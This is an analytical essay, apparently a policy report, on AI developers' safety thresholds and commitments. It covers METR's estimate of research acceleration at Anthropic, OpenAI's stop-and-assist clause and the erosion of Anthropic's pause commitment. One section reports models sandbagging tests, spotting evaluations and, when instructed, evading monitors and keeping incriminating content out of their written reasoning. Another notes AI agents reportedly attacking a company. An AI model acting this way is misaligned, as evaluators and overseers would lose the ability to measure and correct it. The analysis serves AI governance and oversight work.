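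The company then dropped the sixfold figure from its requirements, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. That may well be true, but if nobody can tell how far a model is from the threshold, caution would call for a larger buffer rather than a smaller one.

### What happened at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's assessments became less certain over the year. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for entry-level research then in force. But it said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised for all frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

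This was a sensible way to handle an unclear result. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case about much the same dangers, so it could produce something close to the required response without settling whether the model had crossed. This worked because the response was a document. Few companies would halt their research while it was still unclear whether a model had crossed the threshold.

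METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR, Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including its own tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because METR's earlier research had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it.

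By August, the question was whether the pace had already doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the two versions of Anthropic's next Risk Report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private one gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

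Someone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was well below the early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

METR published that review on 5 November alongside a much larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR conducted the study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it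 free use of its models for the work.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

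The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their recorded scores suggested, which would make the later improvement look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further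 acceleration over the next year.

The central estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depends on the standard of proof. It had not if a company must act only once it is confident that the pace has doubled, but it had if a company must act unless it is confident that the pace has *not* doubled. The policy specifies the factor of 2 but not the level of confidence required.

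The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with progress made without much help from AI. METR's baseline ran until October 2025, when researchers were already using AI to write code. If AI had already sped up progress during that period, a comparison with METR's baseline would understate the acceleration as the policy defines it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would help its rivals do the same. But it means that companies have the most reason to hide the best evidence of a takeoff. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic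 were also unsure how to interpret much of this evidence.

Outsiders using public data would have had trouble seeing the change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump, when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, and no other change in the rate of progress. Including unreleased models rules that out. Mowshowitz also lists Anthropic's earlier estimates of the speedup, which were at least 1.5 in one system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) and about 1.7 in another. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

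Within a week of the study, three different answers had appeared to the question of whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra (2026) argued on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that it had. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version. The other two answers came from Anthropic, and Zinner (2026) compares them in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it amended the prospectus for its stock market listing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. An earlier version had said only that the company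 "may imminently meet" the threshold.

As Zinner notes, Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Counting expected progress also gave an early warning, since Anthropic declared the threshold crossed before any one model had clearly crossed it. But this was not a tripwire in the strict sense, because Anthropic made a judgment from a mass of evidence rather than relying on a test result. Nobody outside the company could have predicted from the published rule whether the announcement would come in August, in November or the following spring.

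METR's study also indicates how long detection takes, since METR published the results twelve weeks after its staff arrived. In a thirteen-week takeoff, that would leave one week to choose a response and carry it out. Evaluators already inside the company, with their methods worked out, could presumably update the estimate much faster. But they would still need enough new models to fit a trend, and a change in pace shows up in a trend only after it has continued for some time.

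### Evidence from elsewhere

In an October report described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own progress and found no significant speedup, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities kept rising at a steady rate. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to most code changes.

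The share of code that AI writes is not a reliable measure of how much it speeds up research, since people may still have to decide what to build, check the results and wait for experiments to finish.

It is harder to say whether Google DeepMind and Anthropic were moving at different speeds. Each has its own index, and only Anthropic's figures had been through an eleven-week outside examination. METR's lower estimate from all developers' models is consistent with Anthropic having accelerated more than its rivals, but equally consistent with both of METR's own explanations. Google DeepMind's account also seems to have shifted. The News International reported at the end of November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. If he meant the phrase in its looser sense, this may not contradict the October report,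 but the ambiguity is another reason to want a number calculated by a published method.

Another approach is to measure one research skill directly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI can choose good experiments, a skill researchers call taste. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them. The same coding agent always ran the experiments, so a model could not score well merely by being a better programmer. For comparison, they recruited human experts and used the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute more efficiently than those best attempts did.

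The result matters to the debate over whether a chip shortage would hold back a software-only takeoff, because a model that learns the same thing from fewer experiments gets more research out of the same machines. But eight bounded tasks are a small sample of what researchers do, which also includes choosing which problem to work on and noticing when a year-long project is going nowhere. A model could beat every expert at choosing experiments and still be unable to replace a research team, so the result does not show that any company has crossed its threshold. TasteVal is useful as an early sign, because a change in research taste should show up in such a test before it changes the pace of a whole company.

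### When the tests fail

Both approaches depend on tests, and good tests are getting harder to write. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, late November 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Harder tests are expensive. Larkfield, the invented company, based its tripwire on forty projects that each take an experienced researcher a month. To confirm that they take that long, Larkfield would have to pay researchers to do them, and a single attempt at each would require more than three years of expert work. Staff would also have to keep the projects secret and replace any that leaked into the training data. A company that has to repeat this every time a model outgrows the test may not be able to write new projects as fast as the models improve.

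Testers can also underestimate a model through ordinary mistakes. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrected some of the model's health-question scores nearly three weeks after release because the test had been set up wrongly. Neither mistake did much harm, but three weeks would be a long time to rely on a wrong score during a takeoff.

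More worryingly, the model itself might distort the result. Models may recognize that they are being tested and behave differently than they would at work, or they may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. It could also control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. These findings show that OpenAI's monitors might not catch a model of this class if it were sandbagging. But they come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing, and they don't show that it would do so on its own. In other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

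For most thresholds, a model that hides an ability is dangerous because it may use the ability later. AI research is slightly different, because a model cannot speed up a company's research without the staff seeing it do good work. A low test score combined with a sudden run of improvements should therefore raise suspicion, which is a reason to watch the company's overall pace of research as well as test each model. This protection is only partial, since METR's estimate of the pace itself came from benchmark scores.

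The protection would also weaken as AI took over the work of assessing AI. Anthropic's policy recommends that once a developer has automated its research, anyone judging the dangers should carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. This is good advice, but following it would take time, and there might be very little time by then.

### Perplexity

If elaborate tests are slow to build and easy to dispute, a simple number that anyone can compute looks attractive. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested using perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of a wider proposal for agreed limits on AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) credits the idea to Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

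A language model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Perplexity looks at the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next. If those were *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave the next three words of a sentence probabilities of one half, one quarter and one eighth. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

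Perplexity has advantages over a test made of research projects. It is quick to compute and needs no human graders, and an inspector could measure it on new text that no model had seen. It also tends to fall smoothly as effective compute rises, so a limit on perplexity, unlike one on training compute, would cover gains from better training methods as well as from extra chips.

The companies would need to agree on details such as the unit of measurement. Different models cut text into pieces of different lengths, and longer pieces are harder to predict. If two models predict text equally well but one uses pieces of four characters and the other pieces of two, the first might have a perplexity of 16 and the second a perplexity of 4. Measuring perplexity per character removes this difference.

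A deeper difficulty is knowing what a given perplexity means. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people were worse at predicting text than even quite small models of the time, which could not do research at all. So no perplexity value naturally corresponds to human ability, and somebody would have to work out from experience which value goes with which dangerous capability. That relationship would also have to hold for later models.

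Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

The first and last objections are closely connected. Companies first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. The second stage can make a model far better at finishing a research project without making it any better at predicting the next word. A company that had reached an agreed perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, with little change in perplexity. It would then be putting its effort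 into the kind of training that teaches models to pursue goals.

A limit is also easier to game than an ordinary benchmark, because the company wants a worse score. For instance, it could leave a certain kind of writing out of the training data, so that the model predicted that kind badly but was still an excellent researcher. An inspector could test the model on many kinds of text, but would have to think of including the kind the company left out.

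Kaplan's objections are stronger against using perplexity as a limit than against using it as one measure among several. If companies regularly reported their models' perplexity on the same secret text, a sudden drop would be an early and easily obtained sign that their training methods had changed. It would not show whether AI had caused the change, which METR needed eleven weeks inside one company to estimate even roughly.

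## Could OpenAI's promise to assist a rival ever take effect?

The stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter depends on a rival's progress, unlike a threshold for a company's own models. OpenAI has said little about how it would judge that progress, and no outsider has a clear legal power to make it keep the promise. The clause will therefore probably take effect only if OpenAI's leaders want it to.

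### What OpenAI promised

In its charter, OpenAI worried that the final stage of AGI development could become a race that left developers too little time for safety. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". It would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

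OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", so it would have to decide for itself whether the rival qualified. It could look at the rival's safety framework, how well the rival had kept to it, and what outside testers had found. But OpenAI would have a conflict of interest, because a favorable judgment would oblige it to stop competing with the rival.

Whether a rival "comes close" depends on the charter's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work". OpenAI did not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages, or whether physical work counts. If it does, a model could be the best AI researcher in the world and start a fast takeoff while still falling well short of AGI. Evidence of a rival's progress would also be hard to get. Anthropic, for example, withholds details that could help competitors such as OpenAI.

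The words "before we do" have at least two readings. They could mean before OpenAI comes close to AGI, so the rival has to be ahead, or before OpenAI has built it, so a rival that is level or slightly behind would also count. The second reading suits the clause's purpose, since a race is most dangerous when the competitors are level. The first fits better with the promise to assist, because a company would normally assist a project that was ahead of its own.

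The example trigger at least contains numbers, but somebody at OpenAI would have to make the forecast. A rival with a 30 percent chance of success each year would just qualify, since its chance over two years is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent. A rival with a 25 percent chance each year would not, since its two-year chance is 44 percent. Nobody can forecast AGI precisely enough to tell those two cases apart. However, a forecast could trigger the clause long before a takeoff began, which is an advantage over a test of ability.

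The table checks the clause against the six parts of a tripwire.

| Part | What the charter provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A safe, well-intentioned rival comes close to AGI "before we do" | Definitions of the key words |
| Test | An example, a better-than-even chance within two years | A method, a schedule and access to the rival's evidence |
| Response | Stop competing and start assisting | Whether OpenAI would close products, lend staff and chips, or merge |
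| Custodian | Nothing | Anyone outside OpenAI who could declare the condition met |
| Rule for amendment | Nothing | Any notice or approval before OpenAI changes the clause |
| Condition for resuming | Nothing | What happens if the rival turns reckless or its project stalls |

No one has been named to decide whether the promise takes effect, so the decision would fall to OpenAI's management and boards. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment by critics of the company. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, whose thinking shaped the first responsible scaling policies. The nine shared directors would have to decide whether a company they also direct should stop competing.

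### Why joining a rival could help

The case for the clause is that companies cut corners on safety because they fear losing, and a company that has joined the leader can no longer lose to it. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of the second and eight months ahead of the third. If the leader stops for three months to fix a safety problem, the second company overtakes it. But once the second company has joined it, the leader can stop for almost eight months and still be first, which gives it up to six extra months for safety work.

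The time gained depends on how far the third company is behind the leader. If the gap were three months, joining forces would add only one month. The clause would therefore help most if two careful companies were far ahead of everyone else, and much less if four or five companies were close together.

Joining also requires less of the leader than pausing, because the leader can keep working. This matters politically, since Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that the United States cannot pause because China won't. Two American companies could join forces without giving China any time to catch up, unless they chose to use up their lead on safety work.

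The promise also fits OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. Under its charter, OpenAI also succeeds if it helps others achieve this. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that fought OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

Even if everyone acts in good faith, the clause faces two serious objections. OpenAI's chips and researchers would make the leader faster as well as safer, and the clause does not require the leader to slow down, so the merged project might use its extra time to speed up the takeoff. Merging would also concentrate the most powerful AI in fewer hands. That gives OpenAI a principled reason to drop the clause, and its newer statements do put more weight on spreading power widely.

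### Who would accept the help?

Anthropic is an obvious candidate for OpenAI's assistance, but its founders left OpenAI partly because they distrusted its leadership, and the assistance clause was part of that dispute. Thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes an account of OpenAI's 2019 negotiations with Microsoft from the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. According to the New Yorker, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

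Amodei and others left OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argues that the split between the two companies has driven a race toward more powerful models. For the promise to apply to Anthropic, OpenAI's leaders would have to call a company founded by these critics "value-aligned". Anthropic would also have to agree to the help, and it could refuse because the clause binds only OpenAI. Accepting might mean letting OpenAI's staff see its best methods.

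Several rivals may also qualify at once. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were within a few months of each other, OpenAI would have to choose which to assist, and its charter has no rule for choosing. The company it passed over would keep racing. Anthropic has made some of its own commitments depend on what competitors do, so OpenAI and Anthropic could each be waiting for the other to decide.

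Investors are a newer obstacle, since OpenAI had no shareholders when it wrote the charter in 2018. The operating agreement of its first commercial company, set up in 2019, put the charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. If OpenAI had stopped competing then, its directors could have cited that agreement when investors complained.

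OpenAI replaced that company in October 2025 with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Its directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests only when they decide safety and security issues. Giving up the race to avoid an accident sounds like a safety decision, but it would also mean giving up the company's revenue, which sounds like a business decision. OpenAI has not published how it distinguishes the two.

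Shareholders also have some power to resist. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit owned 26 percent of the company after the restructuring and would receive more shares if the shares' value rose at least tenfold within fifteen years. So the nonprofit, which is best placed to honor the clause, would lose a great deal of money by doing so.

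The last obstacle is competition law, and its effect depends on what "assisting" means. Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* explains that the test in merger review is whether a deal gives one company control over another's strategic decisions. OpenAI might avoid review by licensing its technology and lending its researchers without a change of control. But antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors not to compete, even if they don't merge, and OpenAI promised to stop competing as well as to assist.

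Even much looser cooperation has worried the companies. In September, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Amodei had asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" joint work on safety. Days later, chatbot subscribers sued several AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement. If the government wanted OpenAI to honor the clause, it could probably remove this obstacle, but OpenAI would take a legal risk by acting before the government did.

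### Has the trigger already been met?

The New Yorker suggested in 2026 that OpenAI had arguably already reached the point at which, under its charter, it might stop competing with other companies and start working with them. The magazine cited a June 2025 blog post in which Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

The post is weak evidence on its own, because it is about AI in general, while the clause requires a particular rival to be close. Later events are stronger evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Not For Private Gain (2026) cites an interview in which Altman predicted that OpenAI would have what he considers AGI, at least for internal use, by the end of 2026. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research.

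If Altman is right about OpenAI, a rival a year behind would reach AGI by the end of 2027, well within the two-year window. Anthropic is unlikely to be further behind than that, given how fast METR found its models improving. Anyone who accepts Altman's forecast should therefore also accept that Anthropic has a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, which is enough to meet the example trigger.

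But the same forecast creates a problem for the argument. If "before we do" means that the rival must be ahead of OpenAI, then OpenAI can say that no rival meets the condition if it expects to have AGI itself within weeks. If the rival only has to come close before OpenAI finishes, Anthropic probably qualifies. Altman may also be using a looser definition of AGI than the charter's. And OpenAI would still have to accept that Anthropic is value-aligned and safety-conscious, which can't be established by a forecast.

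So the argument succeeds on timing but doesn't settle what the clause's two vaguest phrases mean. A reasonable outsider could conclude that OpenAI should already be talking to Anthropic about how to apply the clause. OpenAI could reply, without contradicting the charter, that the two-year figure was only an example of what a trigger "might be".

OpenAI's conduct suggests it would not step aside for a rival. It worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks in late summer 2026, but all three kept competing. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. It proposed shared limits for all developers, under which no company would have to step aside for another.

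### Is the promise still in force?

OpenAI has neither repealed the clause nor recently reaffirmed it in its own words. On 26 April 2026, Altman set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* (2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist promise is not among them. In the passage closest to it, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

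That passage is broader than the clause in one way, since it does not require the other project to be ahead. It is otherwise much weaker, because it is an expectation rather than a commitment, has no trigger, and would not require OpenAI to stop competing. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why" its principles change, but he did not say that changes would need anyone's approval.

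Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That may well be how the company now thinks, since in June OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. But Altman neither withdrew nor mentioned the charter, and the full clause was still on the charter page on 16 August. Not For Private Gain confirmed in September that it was still there.

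OpenAI has a legal reason to leave the page up. It signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) so that the state would not object to its restructuring. The memorandum requires the new company to publish the charter, which it describes as containing the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Delaware obtained a similar condition.

Read literally, this requires OpenAI to keep a document on a website. If OpenAI took the charter down, California could go to the San Francisco court that the memorandum names for disputes. If OpenAI left the charter up but ignored the clause, California would have a much harder case. It could argue that OpenAI had identified the charter's principles as the ones it would use, and that the state had relied on that. OpenAI could answer that it had promised to publish its principles, not to carry out every sentence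 in them, and that the clause leaves its terms to be settled in future agreements. The memorandum does not make the clause directly enforceable.

The memorandum also does not clearly protect the clause from being rewritten. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, including changes to the company's mission or control. The "Delaware charter" mentioned in that list is the company's certificate of incorporation, not the 2018 charter. The memorandum confirms that the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release, but it mentions no power to make OpenAI help a rival.

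Not For Private Gain reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. It said OpenAI had recommitted itself to the clause by adopting the charter, and quoted a lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office who called the charter "one of the key concessions". But it said the promise would be legally binding only if OpenAI put it in the company's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI had not done.

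The promise may be enforceable indirectly, because the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to advance its mission and the state can act if they neglect it. Not For Private Gain argues that in some circumstances the mission might require OpenAI not to compete. A court could treat the promise as evidence of what the mission means, but it would then have to overrule the directors on whether a rival was safe and how close it was to AGI. Such a case could easily take longer than a takeoff.

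California is willing to sue OpenAI. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents on the company Hugging Face. Its caption cites state laws on unfair competition and nuisance, a more familiar basis for a lawsuit than a disputed promise about a rival's progress.

The memorandum could even delay the clause. If assisting a rival meant a merger that changed who controlled OpenAI, the 21-day notice would use up almost a quarter of a three-month takeoff. Negotiating the deal would probably take far longer. OpenAI's restructuring took ten months from the first public proposal to completion, and it did not involve joining a competitor. OpenAI could save some negotiating time by drafting an agreement now. In September, Not For Private Gain asked it to disclose what it had done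 to prepare.

### The trigger in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI made another promise that depended on AGI, this one to Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows what happened to that term.

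The charter's definition was too loose for a contract worth billions of dollars. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't directly measure what an AI system can do. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in its laboratory years before it made $100 billion in profit, and a very useful product could earn that much without being AGI.

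In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. On 27 February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged.

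Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the trigger. Under the deal announced on 27 April, the day after Altman published *Our principles*, Microsoft has a non-exclusive license through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Siegler explains the change as a trade in which Microsoft let OpenAI sell its models through Amazon's cloud service and OpenAI gave up the AGI term.

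Companies can work with dates much more easily than with a declaration of AGI. Under the old term, Microsoft could lose valuable rights because of an expert panel's verdict, so it had good reason to negotiate the term's removal. OpenAI got something it wanted in return, and the two companies needed nobody else's agreement.

The public also had an interest in the term. Not For Private Gain points out that excluding AGI from Microsoft's rights had left OpenAI free not to commercialize it, if that was best for humanity. But the public was not a party to the contract and could not insist that the term be kept.

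This history suggests that the stop-and-assist clause needs more than a better definition. Microsoft's contract gained a numerical threshold and then a panel, and one party had strong reason to enforce its rights, but the trigger disappeared before anyone used it. Even a more precise stop-and-assist clause would need someone outside OpenAI who could stop the company from trading it away.

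## How did Anthropic's commitment to pause change?

Anthropic's commitment to pause was more precise than OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, and it applied to models that Anthropic could test itself. But it lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic made the commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, loosened some of the surrounding rules in 2024 and 2025, and dropped the commitment itself in February 2026. The company still promises to delay models in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

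### How the first version implied a pause

Anthropic built the first RSP around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level matched a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and it required much stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards those models would need.

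Anthropic's commitment to pause followed from its AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If tests showed that a model had reached ASL-3 but Anthropic needed four more months to finish the ASL-3 safeguards, it would have to wait those four months before scaling further or releasing the model. Anthropic wrote that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling", a line Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

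Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below, so that it would always know at what point it might next have to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that Anthropic originally allowed itself only a narrow exception. It could loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it.

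### Changes before the first real test

Anthropic logs changes to its policy at the end of the document, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The table lists the main changes before the 2026 rewrite.

| Date and version | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | Test after a fourfold rise in effective compute or three months of later improvements to a model | Allow six months of later improvements | Frequent tests were crowding out thorough ones |
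| October 2024 (2.0) | A model that can copy itself and adapt without human help triggers stricter safeguards | The same ability triggers more tests and faster preparation | At the level first chosen, the ability does not call for ASL-3 safeguards |
| October 2024 (2.0) | Loosen limits only in an extreme emergency | Loosen limits if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | None in the log |
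| March 2025 (2.1) | Define the next level's tests by the time models reach the current level | Reconsider every threshold whenever safeguards move up a level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 (2.2) | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse is likelier to come through other routes |

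The rule about self-copying models was a tripwire until Anthropic removed the automatic response, which made it a checkpoint. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. That is a fair reason to revise a first draft, but it means that a published threshold may be only a placeholder, and outsiders cannot easily tell which thresholds are.

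In the same version, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and said it would instead make a written case that each model was still far enough from the thresholds. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. A written case can draw on more evidence than a test score, but it also makes it harder for anyone outside Anthropic to show that a model has failed.

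The wider exception mattered more than either of these changes, but Anthropic left it out of the log's list of notable changes. The exception no longer required an imminent catastrophe, only that a rival create a serious risk by crossing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including that from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that the exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

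Anthropic made both of the 2025 changes shortly before it first had to meet the ASL-3 standard. It dropped the promise about next-level tests on 31 March, excluded more insiders on 14 May, and released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May. Under the old promise, it would have needed to define its ASL-4 tests by that release.

Anthropic excluded insiders because it believed the weapons danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft. That may be right, but a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give everyone an unguarded model.

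Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even skilled technical employees with authorized access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. If they had read the old wording correctly, Anthropic had to hold back its model or change the standard. The pause commitment was meant for that choice, and Anthropic changed the standard.

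### What the old policy achieved

Anthropic never announced a pause under the old policy, but the policy did affect what the company built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, researchers developed classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the RSP. Many departments had to cooperate to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and make sure that partners who sold the models applied the same rules. A public goal with the leadership's support gave busy people a reason to help. Karnofsky is defending his own employer, though he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

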